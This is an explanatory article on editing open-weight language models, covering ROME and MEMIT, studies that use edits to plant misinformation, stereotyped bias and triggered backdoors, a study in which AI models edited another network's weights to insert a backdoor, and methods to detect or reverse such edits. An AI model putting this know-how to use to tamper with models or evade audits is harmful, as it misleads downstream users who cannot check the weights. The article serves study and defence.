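# The Dual-Use Debate over Editing Open-Weight Language Models

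## How model editing works and why some researchers call it a safety risk

An open-weight language model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run, change and republish. The parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that, together with the input, determine what the model writes. Meta's Llama 3 is a well-known open-weight model. People share original and modified copies of such models on hosting sites such as Hugging Face.

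Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes a chosen fact or behaviour in a trained model without retraining it. Researchers developed it because facts go out of date and retraining a large model is expensive. But the same methods can also replace correct answers with false ones, and anyone who edits an open-weight model this way can publish the altered copy. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one of the best-known editing methods in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and warned that people could use it to add misinformation or bias to a model. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed this concern in *Position*, arguing that editing poses serious safety risks that the field has largely overlooked.

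### Rewriting one association

Editing research usually treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). An edit replaces the object, for example with Paris. Doing this by changing weights requires some idea of which weights matter.

Meng and colleagues looked for the internal states that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, uses to recall facts. They ran each factual prompt three times, first normally, then with noise added to the subject's name, and finally with the same noise but a single internal state copied back from the normal run. Over 1,000 statements, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of that effect came through the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each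 layer that processes each token position separately.

An MLP contains two weight matrices. The output of the earlier one, after a nonlinear step, serves as a key, a vector that stands for the subject. The later matrix, W, multiplies that key and produces a value, a vector that carries what the model has stored about the subject. Put many keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V, and the picture is simply WK ≈ V. To edit a fact is then to change W so that one key retrieves a different value. The method of Meng and colleagues, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, does so by adding this matrix to W:

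ΔW = (v∗ − Wk∗) k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Here k∗ is the key for the subject, which ROME computes by averaging over short random texts that end in the subject's name. The new value, v∗, is the vector an optimiser finds when it tries to make the new object as probable as possible, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Space Needle is a". C is KKᵀ, the uncentred covariance of the keys, which describes the directions that ordinary keys occupy. ROME estimates it once from Wikipedia text. The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row, and ⁻¹ marks the inverse matrix.

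The term (v∗ − Wk∗) is the difference between the desired value and the value W now returns for k∗. It is a column vector and k∗ᵀC⁻¹ is a row vector, so their product is a rank-one matrix, which gives the method its name. The denominator is a number that scales the result so that (W + ΔW)k∗ equals v∗ exactly. Of all the changes that meet this condition, ROME's disturbs the other stored pairs least, measured by squared error.

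Even the edit that changes the outputs for other keys least can still change some of them, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that W leaves every key unchanged, and suppose the edit should send k∗ = (1, 0) to v∗ = (0, 1). Before the edit, Wk∗ is (1, 0), so the gap v∗ − Wk∗ is (−1, 1), and the denominator in the update formula is 1. Multiplying the column (−1, 1) by the row (1, 0) gives a ΔW with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so the edited matrix W + ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

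This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended. It still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1), because that key has no component along k∗. But it now sends (1, 1) to (0, 2) instead of (1, 1), which is an unintended change. The output for any key x changes by the gap multiplied by k∗ᵀC⁻¹x / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗), so the edit also changes the outputs for keys that overlap with k∗. The factor C⁻¹ reduces that overlap along directions that ordinary text uses heavily, but it cannot remove it for every key.

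Researchers score an edit on efficacy, generalization and specificity (also known as locality). *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of editing a model to say that Michael Jordan plays baseball. Efficacy is whether the prompt used for the edit now yields baseball, generalization is whether a rephrased question does too, and specificity is whether the model still says Kobe Bryant plays basketball. These edits work in only one direction, so benign and malicious editors alike need separate edits for "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

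"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" introduced MEMIT, which edits many facts at once and spreads the changes across several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model). After MEMIT inserted 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, its efficacy was 98.9% and its generalization 88.6%, while specificity fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored near 50% on all three measures.

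ROME and MEMIT are locate-and-edit methods: they find the weights tied to a fact and rewrite them directly. Other families work differently:

- Meta-learning methods such as MEND train a helper network that predicts the weight change for a new fact.
- Memory-based methods such as SERAC keep new facts in a separate store and consult it when a question is relevant.
- In-context methods such as IKE put the new fact into the prompt.

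In-context editing does not change a model's weights, so a republished weight file cannot contain such an edit. The worry about tampered downloads therefore applies mainly to locate-and-edit and meta-learning methods.

### What editing is for

Most work on model editing is meant for routine maintenance. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, which introduced the editing method MEMIT, mentions adding breaking news to search models and details of a company's products to the model it uses. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes a software library for editing, gives the example of changing a model's answer about the US president to Joe Biden, which was correct then but is now out of date.

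Developers can also use model editing to protect privacy. Models memorise personal details from their training text, and *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) describes a method that finds these details with data-extraction attacks and then edits them out. The method suits structured personal information but not secrets that depend on context, and it relies on the training data, which many developers do not release.

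Editing can also target behaviour. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) introduced DINM, a method that reduces toxic output in a few tuning steps from a single example. But Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* that some of the apparent success came from edited models that had stopped producing sensible text, because a safety classifier rates output such as "Car. Car. Car." as harmless. Detoxification was robust only for certain models, a limited number of targets and some languages.

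For benign uses, retrieval is an alternative to editing. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared weight edits with a simple system that retrieves the updated fact and supplies it with the question. Retrieval did better in every condition tested. This affects the dual-use balance because an organisation that runs its own model can attach a database of corrections, but an attacker who hands over a weight file has to put the falsehood in the weights, since they cannot count on the victim to attach anything.

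### Why the tools suit an attacker

Youssef and colleagues base their case on the properties of the editing tools, demonstrated misuse, unverified redistribution and low awareness. They argue that the tools would appeal to a malicious user because editing is accessible, affordable, effective and hard to detect.

Model editing is accessible. With EasyEdit, a user picks a method, writes a prompt and the desired answer, and calls one function. The code and tutorials for beginners are public.

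Youssef and colleagues take their figures for the computing resources editing requires from Wang and colleagues' EasyEdit tests, which timed ten edits on LLaMA-7B. MEND took under 7 seconds once its helper network was trained, and MEMIT took almost 170. Both numbers leave out preparation. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) reports over 7 hours to train MEND on one question-answering dataset, and hours to days to compute the text statistics (the matrix C) that ROME and MEMIT need. This preparation is done once per model, so it matters less when someone makes many edits. Newer methods have also reduced it. *UltraEdit* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) needs no helper network, edits over seven times faster than the previous best method and can edit a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. In the EasyEdit tests, ROME needed 31 GB and MEND 46. The claim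 that editing requires few computing resources is therefore stronger now than when Youssef and colleagues made it.

Meng and colleagues report that ROME achieved 99.8% efficacy and 88.1% generalization when used to edit GPT-2 XL on zsRE, a standard set of factual questions. Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) reached 99.6% efficacy in the same test, so the efficacy figure alone is not a strong argument for editing. The methods differed in specificity, which measures whether an edit leaves neighbouring subjects unchanged. Meng and colleagues tested this on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements that more closely matches an attacker's task. When asked about neighbouring subjects, the unedited model favoured the right answer 78.1% of the time, the ROME-edited model 75.4%, and the fine-tuned model 40.4%.

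The comparison with fine-tuning is central to Youssef and colleagues' case. The table below shows some of their estimates. LoRA and BitFit are forms of fine-tuning that need few computing resources. LoRA trains small added matrices, and BitFit adjusts a small selection of the existing weights.

| Method | Examples needed to change one fact | Original weights changed | Weights added |
|---|---|---|---|
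| Full fine-tuning | thousands | 100% | none |
| LoRA | hundreds | none | about 1% |
| BitFit | hundreds | about 0.01% | none |
| MEND | 1 | up to 4% | none |
| ROME | 1 | up to 1% | none |
| MEMIT | 1 | up to 3.4% | none |

This comparison may overstate two differences between editing and fine-tuning. BitFit, a fine-tuning method, changes a smaller share of the weights than any of the editors, so changing few weights is not unique to editing. The gap in how much data the methods need has also narrowed, or perhaps was never as wide as the table suggests. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed that earlier studies had run fine-tuning badly, training on one fact until the model learned it and then moving to the next, so that later facts overwrote earlier ones. Using 1,000 facts with one question-and-answer pair each, they returned to the usual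 practice of making repeated passes over the whole set, which raised the success rate of one fine-tuning variant on LLaMA-3-8B from 75.3% to 99.7%. Their refined version kept working through 100,000 edits and on a model of 72 billion parameters.

So specialised editors are not the only way to make many precise changes. This weakens the claim that editing is uniquely suited to misuse, but it offers little reassurance about downloaded models, because it adds another method that takes little compute. A defence aimed only at ROME-style edits would also miss part of the problem.

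### Two senses of "hard to detect"

Youssef and colleagues use "stealthy" to mean that editing can leave irrelevant knowledge and general capabilities intact. An edited model with this behavioural stealth scores and answers like the original except on the targeted matter, so a buyer who runs the usual benchmarks sees nothing odd. Weight-level stealth is different and means that inspecting the parameters does not reveal the edit.

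The definition in *Position* covers only behavioural stealth, but when *Position* compares editing with fine-tuning, it adds that edits change few weights and are therefore hard to spot or trace. Its lay summary calls the methods "difficult to detect" without saying in which sense.

High specificity scores support only the behavioural claim, and for ROME there is good reason to doubt the other one. Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones gives zero everywhere except in a single matrix, whose rows are all multiples of the same vector. In the two-dimensional example, the rows of ΔW were (−1, 0) and (1, 0), both multiples of the edited key. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one pattern to help identify edited layers. In *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) worked out which subjects an editor had changed,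 with recall above 99% on Llama3-8B-Instruct. They had the weights from before and after the edit, and a list of candidate subjects that included the true ones.

A small edit is easy to find by comparing the model's weights with those of a clean original. This check is impossible without the original, and it is much less useful if the publisher has also fine-tuned the whole model, because the difference then includes all the changes from that training as well as the edit.

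### Misuse, redistribution and awareness

One argument that model editing is a safety risk is that researchers have used it in published experiments to plant backdoors (behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger), inject bias and misinformation, and break safety training.

The argument from redistribution rests on the fact that hosting platforms let users download a model, change it and share the result, sometimes under a name close to the original's. Youssef and colleagues describe a publisher who offers a model as better at summarising news because it was fine-tuned on a large news dataset. The improvement may be real, and a user who tests the summaries will find that they are good, but the same file can also carry a few edits that favour a political view. On this account, there is no check that the model is solely the product of the training its publisher describes.

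The awareness argument concerns both the public and institutions. People trust fluent text, and those who notice a false answer will probably take it for an ordinary AI mistake, which helps hide a deliberate edit. Youssef and colleagues credit the EU's AI Act with recognising deliberate alteration of models, but they found that most other rules addressed training and its data, if they addressed risk at all. They similarly criticise Anthropic's safety policy and the British AI Safety Institute for focusing on risks inherent in the models. Their survey describes the situation in early 2025, and this argument is the most likely of the four to become outdated.

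They then ask who would suffer, and sort people into four groups:

- Creators build models from scratch. They have the skills to avoid a tampered model, but an altered copy of a popular release could damage their reputation and reach millions of users.
- Fine-tuners adapt existing models to a domain. They too are rated as having low vulnerability, although a doctored coding model, for instance, could put security holes into their customers' software.
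- Direct users run open models themselves or through an interface, often for privacy, as a journalist with sensitive material might. Their vulnerability is medium, because a new model that promises better results in their field is tempting.
- Indirect users read text or run software that a model helped to produce, often without knowing it. Their vulnerability is high, since they cannot see which model was involved, let alone check it.

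The authors based these ratings on their own judgement, giving reasoning for each but no count of incidents. They rate the likelihood of attack as "high" for all four groups, so that rating does little to show which group to protect first. The vulnerability ratings are more useful, and suggest that the people most exposed to an edited model are those who did not choose to use one.

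## Experiments on malicious edits: how well they work and what they damage

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024; final version in the AAAI proceedings, March 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues ran an early systematic test of model editing as an attack. They edited five open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-3-8B, two versions of Mistral-7B, Alpaca-7B and Vicuna-7B) in three ways: with ROME, by fine-tuning a single layer, and by putting the false statement in the prompt. The prompt method often scored highest, but only the other two matter for downloaded models.

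### Injecting misinformation and bias

Some of the false statements, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", contradicted common knowledge. Others, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination", used rare technical terms, and Chen and colleagues call these long-tail misinformation. Besides efficacy and generalization, they measured portability, which is whether an edit carries over to questions whose answers it implies. For example, a model edited to give the false answer about vaccines should also give it when asked about "immunizations".

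The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. Before editing, the model gave the false answers to at most 10% of the questions.

| Method | Type of falsehood | Efficacy | Generalization | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | commonsense | 90% | 70% | 72% |
| ROME | long-tail | 52% | 47% | 29% |
| Single-layer fine-tuning | commonsense | 88% | 72% | 86% |
| Single-layer fine-tuning | long-tail | 67% | 62% | 62% |

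How well the edits worked depended heavily on the model. For commonsense falsehoods, ROME's efficacy ranged from 45% on Alpaca-7B to 90% on Llama-3-8B, and single-layer fine-tuning's ranged from 29% to 88%.

Chen and colleagues injected bias by editing models to give stereotyped answers to questions that do not give enough information to answer, for example that the poor performer in a math class is female. On Llama-3-8B, ROME raised the share of such answers from 44% to 92% for gender and from 15% to 100% for race. The scores move in steps of about 4 points, which implies that each is based on only about 25 test questions, so small differences mean little.

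The researchers then tested whether injecting one biased sentence affects the model's other answers. They injected five sentences per type of bias into Llama-3-8B, one at a time, and averaged the results on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. After a ROME edit with a gender-biased sentence, the share of biased answers rose from 63.8% to 86.4% on gender, from 29.6% to 51.1% on race and from 59.9% to 76.0% on sexual orientation. It fell slightly on disability.

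Chen and colleagues call this a catastrophic effect on fairness, but the bias edits may have made the model less likely to answer "unknown" in general, without teaching it any stereotype about race. The edits replace "unknown" with a group, and the score treats "unknown" and similar answers as unbiased and any answer that picks a person or group as biased. The effect also did not follow the topic of the edit, since a race-biased sentence raised the gender score to 89.6%, more than a gender-biased sentence did. Either way, the edit changed answers far from its target, and a buyer who ran a bias test might notice.

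Inserting misinformation into Llama-3-8B with one ROME edit changed its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning very little. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and from 35.8% to 35.2% on the trivia questions of NaturalQuestions. Scores for mathematics and semantic reasoning moved by less than a tenth of a point. Edits that corrected a model's mistakes had similarly small effects, so a buyer could not use these benchmarks to detect a malicious edit or to distinguish it from a benign one.

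Another early attack, BadEdit (2024), adapted model editing to plant backdoors. Attackers had usually done this by fine-tuning a model on poisoned data. Youssef and colleagues report that BadEdit needs as few as 15 poisoned samples and about 120 seconds, and that its backdoors survive later fine-tuning. In their example, a bank uses a language model to decide on loans, and an applicant who knows the trigger is always approved. They also cite Hazra and colleagues (2024), who used ROME to insert an unethical response and found that the model then produced more unethical responses on other topics.

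### High success, low locality

In May 2026, Mao, Lin and colleagues combined several of these tests into one benchmark, *EditRisk-Bench*. It covers the risks of misinformation, bias and safety violations (harmful output that a model's safety training should prevent). They edited Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with five methods, including ROME and MEMIT. They also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, but only with methods that work through the prompt, so those results are not evidence about the effects of altering weights.

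The table gives their results for ROME on single-step factual questions. Locality here is the share of unrelated questions on which the edited model keeps its original answer.

| Model | Edit success, before and after | Portability, before and after | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22% → 99% | 22% → 58% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 26% → 54% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% → 99% | 22% → 56% | 41% |

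Llama-3-8B had a locality of 42%, meaning it changed its answers to more than half of the questions the edit should not have affected. Yet Mao and colleagues conclude that malicious editing largely preserves general capabilities. After five misinformation edits with ROME, Llama-3-8B's scores fell by 1.1 points on BoolQ, 1.1 on NaturalQuestions and 1.3 on semantic reasoning, but did not fall on mathematics.

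Both results can be right because they come from different questions. General benchmarks cover many topics and include few questions about an edited subject, while locality questions are paired with a particular edit. ROME changes what the model retrieves for a subject, so other facts about that subject are especially at risk, and the editing benchmark takes its counterfactual items from RippleEdits, a dataset built to study how edits affect related facts. The 42% is therefore evidence of damage close to the edit, though the general benchmark scores are evidence that the damage isn't widespread. An attacker could accept this damage, since a buyer is more likely to run a standard benchmark than to ask a series of questions about the edited subject.

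Locality scores are a poor guide to whether an edit has damaged the model as a whole. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from GPT-2 XL. One edit had a perfect locality score but raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from about 69 to over 6,000. The damaged model got 55% on a two-choice reasoning test, close to guessing. Another edit scored zero on locality, but the model's perplexity was 68 and it got 71% on the same test.

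The stealth figures for bias edits in *EditRisk-Bench* match those of Chen and colleagues to the last digit, including the error margins, so they do not count as an independent replication. The misinformation and safety figures are different.

Mao and colleagues also asked questions that require linking several facts, such as who leads the country where a given person was born. After ROME edits, Llama-3-8B recalled the edited facts every time but gave the final answer that followed from them only 21% of the time, up from 16%. A planted falsehood works mainly when someone asks about it directly. Edits that reflected real changes in the world did better, at 46%, and Mao and colleagues suggest that models learn plausible facts more easily. But about three quarters of the questions about real changes needed only two steps, against 38% of the questions about false facts, so easier questions may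 explain some of the gap.

### Whether editing ruins the model

If editing wrecks a model, nobody will use it and the attack fails. Yang, Sun and colleagues found that a single edit can wreck a model. When they used ROME to add the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter to GPT-J, the model stopped producing coherent text. They then applied each edit in CounterFact to a fresh copy of GPT-J. The 30 copies with the highest perplexity scored little better than chance on three standard tests.

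In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024), the same group traced the collapse to ROME's code. ROME's update formula divides by k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗, where k∗ is the subject's averaged key. This number is always positive when the same key is on both sides, but the original code used the averaged key on one side and the key of the bare subject, with no text before it, on the other. The two keys are usually similar. But when the subject is a single token at the very start of a prompt, they differ considerably, the denominator comes close to zero, and the update becomes enormous. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for ordinary ones.

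Using the averaged key throughout prevented the collapse. In GPT-2 XL, the worst perplexity among the collapse cases fell from 26,085 to 71. But the repaired edits mostly did not work, with an efficacy of 5% on those cases. Putting random text before each test prompt raised efficacy to 100%, but an attacker cannot rely on users to do that.

This fault matters less for newer models such as Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral, because they place a special marker at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first. On Llama-2-7B, only 21 of 21,919 CounterFact edits caused collapse, and all 21 had subjects ending in a full stop. The original fault is still easy to reproduce, however. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for inspecting edits, reports that an edit placing China in Antarctica raised a model's perplexity 50-fold, while one placing Sri Lanka south of Australia left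 it almost unchanged.

Repeated editing causes more persistent damage. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied edits one after another and found that most methods preserved Llama-2-7B's abilities for fewer than about 20 edits, while PMET preserved them for hundreds. After 10,000 successive edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models answered every input with an empty string or random characters. Safety scores had already fallen after a few dozen edits.

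Youssef and colleagues reply that improved methods fix these problems, and that side effects appear mostly in locate-and-edit methods. They are right about collapse from a single edit, but less convincing about repeated edits. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), which they cite for a sturdier version of ROME, reports that performance still degrades at scale and calls this an inherent limitation. Other kinds of methods can also damage models. Yang, Sun and colleagues made dozens of edits chosen for their difficulty, using four methods that included fine-tuning and MEND, and nearly all combinations of method and model collapsed.

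However, many attacks do not need repeated edits. Planting a false answer about one medicine or one politician takes a single edit, or a few if the falsehood must also hold when the question is reversed. The attacker also chooses the subject and can discard a damaged copy before anyone else sees it. Decay after many edits hinders someone who wants to slant a model's answers across a whole field, but it offers little protection against a narrow falsehood.

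#### Shallow edits

A different criticism is that edits attach a word to a name more than they change what a model knows. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine editing methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it also tends to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

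With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, the edit's target word appeared in 98% of answers to ordinary prompts from CounterFact and in 69% of answers to negated ones. On the zsRE questions, the figures were 96% and 87%. Liu and colleagues describe the failure as total, but on one of their four datasets the negated figure was only 6%. The negation test is a little ambiguous, because a model that still associates Darrieux with French could correctly output that her language was not English. But it is unlikely to produce the target word so often by chance.

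Their true-or-false test is easier to interpret. They showed the edited model the new fact as a complete statement and asked whether it was true. Qwen2.5-7B, edited with MEMIT, had produced the new answer for 93% of the CounterFact prompts but judged only 37% of the statements true. On two other datasets, it judged fewer than 15% true.

This is a serious defect for someone maintaining a model, because the correction fails when users ask about it in another form. It matters less to an attacker, because a user who asks a plain question still gets the false answer, although one who asks the model to check that answer may get the truth. The experiment used 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so it does not show how a model behaves after a single edit.

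#### What later fine-tuning removes

Downloaders often fine-tune a model before using it, which could erase a planted fact. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested this in 254 configurations in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, first released as a preprint in November 2025. They edited models with MEMIT, MEND or AlphaEdit (a locate-and-edit method designed to limit interference with other knowledge), then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks.

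Fine-tuning generally weakened the edits, but by very different amounts. After 100 MEMIT edits on zsRE questions, full fine-tuning lowered the edits' success rate from 99% to 98% on GPT-J, but from 86% to 23% on Llama-2. LoRA weakened the edits more than full fine-tuning did on GPT-J, to 89%, but less on Llama-2, to 76%. AlphaEdit's edits were often more fragile. After 1,000 of them on Llama-2, LoRA cut the success rate from 93% to 50%.

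Fine-tuning only the edited layers removed more of the edits than fine-tuning all layers. With 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2, edit success on CounterFact fell from 96% to 66%, whereas fine-tuning all layers left it at 98%. However, the model scored 65% on the new tasks instead of 82%, and the method requires knowing which layers to train. Removing an edit did not always restore the original answer. In one case, an edit changed the answer from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model said London.

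A downloader therefore cannot count on ordinary fine-tuning to remove malicious edits, and running the model without fine-tuning leaves them in place. These results don't show how well a single edit survives, because the smallest batch contained 100. The reported durability of BadEdit's backdoors doesn't settle this, since a backdoor is a different kind of change from a new fact.

### Whether editing adds a new risk

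Even malicious edits that work may matter little if attackers could do the same things by other means. Youssef and colleagues argue that editing can make flaws more targeted and severe, even though unedited models already contain biases, falsehoods and possibly backdoors. They add that many methods for finding bias and misinformation rely on systematic patterns, which a narrow edit may not produce.

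Malicious edits differ from accidental flaws because they can be targeted, but this separates them less clearly from deliberate fine-tuning, which can also be targeted. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning one layer of Llama-3-8B planted falsehoods about as well as the editing method ROME did, and it did better on long-tail falsehoods.

*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, November 2026) allows a more direct comparison. The researchers gave general-purpose language models the weights of another network and a plain-language description of a backdoor, and asked them to edit the weights to add it. The editing models had no examples from the task and could not run the target network or compute gradients, so they had to work out the changes from the weights themselves, an approach known as weight-space programming.

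The most relevant target was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters that the researchers had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. The backdoor was supposed to make it choose "Sports" whenever a certain word appeared at the end of an article. The researchers compared an edit by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data:

| Version of the Qwen model | Triggered articles labelled Sports | Accuracy on normal articles | Normal articles wrongly labelled Sports | Weights changed |
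|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.94% | 94.79% | 0.70% | – |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 100% | 94.02% | 1.25% | 99.84% |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 94.50% | 0.95% | 0.02% |

The edit was as effective as poisoned fine-tuning and did slightly less damage. When both attacks started from a version trained with LoRA, the edit again kept higher accuracy, though it caused slightly more false "Sports" labels.

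The other four editing models failed on Qwen. The trigger had no effect after edits by GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi-V3 and Tencent Hy4, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached only 3.45%. Kimi's edit also lowered accuracy on normal articles to 81%, and DeepSeek's lowered it to 76%. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, all five editing models succeeded, and GPT-6 Astra needed to change only six numbers. Four of the five succeeded on an image classifier with 11 million parameters.

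These targets are far smaller than the models most people download, and sorting articles into four categories is much simpler than writing free text. Each target had one fixed trigger. A perfect score for one edited file shows that the attack is possible, but not that it is reliable. Wang, Lu and Li lack complete records of the editing attempts, so they cannot say how often a request succeeds or how often a model refuses.

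Poisoned fine-tuning produced the same backdoor, which supports the objection as far as results go. But the methods differ in what the attacker has to supply. Poisoned fine-tuning requires suitable data and someone able to run the training. ROME and similar methods had already removed most of that work for changing a single fact, but a backdoor still required a specialised method such as BadEdit and some poisoned samples. With GPT-6 Astra, the attacker supplied the weights and a description.

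The evidence that editing saves money is weaker. Fine-tuning the small Qwen model on poisoned data used 12 to 13 GiB of graphics memory, which a good consumer card can provide, and Wang, Lu and Li did not measure how much computing the edits took. Their results better support the claim that editing reduces the skill an attacker needs. That skill now comes from an OpenAI model, so the company could refuse such requests or watch for them, which nobody can do when an attacker runs ROME on their own computer. This safeguard would disappear if an open-weight model could make the same edits.

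## Experiments on detecting, reversing and preventing edits

An inspector's ability to learn about a downloaded model depends on the information they start with. Some experiments assumed that the inspector had a trusted copy of the original model, others a list of facts that an attacker may have changed, and a few only the downloaded weights. Nearly all used models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, and most assumed that the inspector knew which editing method to look for.

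### Comparing a model with its original

Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, call detection trivial when the original weights are available, but comparing the two sets of weights does not show what a change does. Sun and colleagues' method provides much of this missing information by recovering the edited subjects from the weights before and after an edit.

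For a ROME edit, multiplying ΔW by C cancels the factor C⁻¹ in the update formula, so every row of the product is a multiple of k∗, the key of the edited subject. A batch edit with MEMIT mixes many keys, but the inspector can still find the space they span. The rank of ΔW gives the number of edits, N. Singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size, then gives N directions that span the edited keys. The inspector computes a key for each candidate name and ranks the names by how much of each key lies in that space. This works because a subject's key changes little with the words around it.

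In batches of 10, 50 or 100 edits made with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the method found 93% to 100% of the edited subjects on average, depending on the model and dataset. Comparing only the two models' outputs was much less reliable, finding 43% to 69% of the subjects in batches of 100 on Llama-3. A further step is meant to identify the question each edit targeted by checking where the edited model has become much more certain than the original. For MEMIT edits from CounterFact, the right question template came first in about half the cases and in the top 20 at least 94% of the time. On zsRE, it came first in 4% to 40% of cases.

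An auditor could use this analysis to check a publisher's account of an update. If a company says it corrected some dates but the analysis turns up a politician's name, the auditor has reason to question that account. But developers also use edits to erase personal data, and the same analysis can help someone recover it. If a developer edits someone's phone number out of a model and releases the new version, anyone who kept the old version can compare the two, find out whose data the edit removed, and ask the old model for the number.

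Sun and colleagues also propose a defence that hides the subjects of privacy edits, but it would disguise malicious edits too. An honest developer could avoid this problem by giving an auditor the list of edits in confidence, but a malicious publisher would not, so auditors have reason to want edits that remain readable.

### Checking a list of suspect facts

An inspector who doesn't have the original model can ask a model about particular facts and look for signs of editing in how it answers. Youssef and three co-authors from *Position* introduced this task in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024). They edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J with four methods and kept the edits that worked. For each fact, they recorded the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities and the internal state from which the model predicts the next token. They trained AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many small decision trees,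 on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged facts that had been edited) with recall (the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged). In a control run on unedited models, the classifier scored 46% to 50%, about what guessing would give. MALMEN is a meta-learning method like MEND, designed to make many edits at once.

| Editing method | F1, same model and dataset | F1, fine-tuned model and unfamiliar dataset |
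|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98% | 83–91% |
| MEMIT | 74–89% | 70–77% |
| MEND | 54–81% | – |
| MALMEN | 62–76% | 7–64% |

ROME edits are the easiest to detect because they make the model unusually confident in the inserted answer. MEND also raises the model's confidence in unedited facts, which makes edited and unedited facts harder to tell apart, and MALMEN changes the probabilities only slightly. The scores of 7% and 26% for MALMEN came from classifiers trained on zsRE and tested on CounterFact.

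Classifiers trained on edits to a base model worked about as well on an instruction-tuned version of it. For ROME edits to GPT2-XL, the F1 was 95% instead of 97%. An inspector can therefore train a classifier on edits to a clean base model and use it to check somebody else's fine-tuned copy.

Li and colleagues also tried to identify the type of edit. Their classifiers sorted facts into six groups: unedited, ordinary updates, and four harmful kinds (misinformation, bias, offensive content and encouragement of harmful behaviour). The average F1 over 92 tests was 74.5%, and even the best classifier made errors 13.8% of the time. When tested on editing methods that were not in their training data, the two strongest classifiers kept more than 60% of their usual performance in 111 of 144 comparisons.

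The classifiers did about as well on failed edits as on successful ones, and Li and colleagues conclude that failed edits leave traces too. But the classifiers may partly have recognised the topic. One that saw only the text of the question and answer scored 72% to 82%, while the best one that used internal states scored 77% to 85%. Unedited facts, which came from the same kinds of sources as the edited ones, were the hardest group to identify, as one would expect if the classifiers relied heavily on topic.

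In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) reached an average F1 of 84.2% across six methods for editing or removing knowledge, and they did so without training a classifier. However, they too started from a given set of facts.

Needing such a list is a serious limitation, because the attacker chooses the fact and the inspector has to guess it. An inspector who guesses correctly and knows the true answer can also ask the model and check its answer. The classifier adds evidence about whether a wrong answer came from an edit or from ordinary training, which helps more with tracing blame than with protecting users.

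### Reading the planted answer from the weights

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes a method that needs no list. The researchers put an edited matrix into the model, feed the model the same five meaningless tokens each time, and train the other weights in that layer until the model outputs the answer the edit planted. After training on 600 edited matrices with known answers, the model can often produce the planted answer for a new matrix.

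For ROME and an improved version of it, accuracy ranged from 89% on Qwen2.5-7B to over 99% on GPT2-XL, and it was at least 85% even for kinds of relation absent from training. A variant of the method recovered over 99% of MEND's planted answers on two GPT models. It recovered 91% of MEMIT's on Qwen2.5-7B but only 66% on Mistral-7B, and less than 3% of AlphaEdit's. According to the researchers, tracing depends on the planted answer being excessively strong in the weights, which AlphaEdit avoids.

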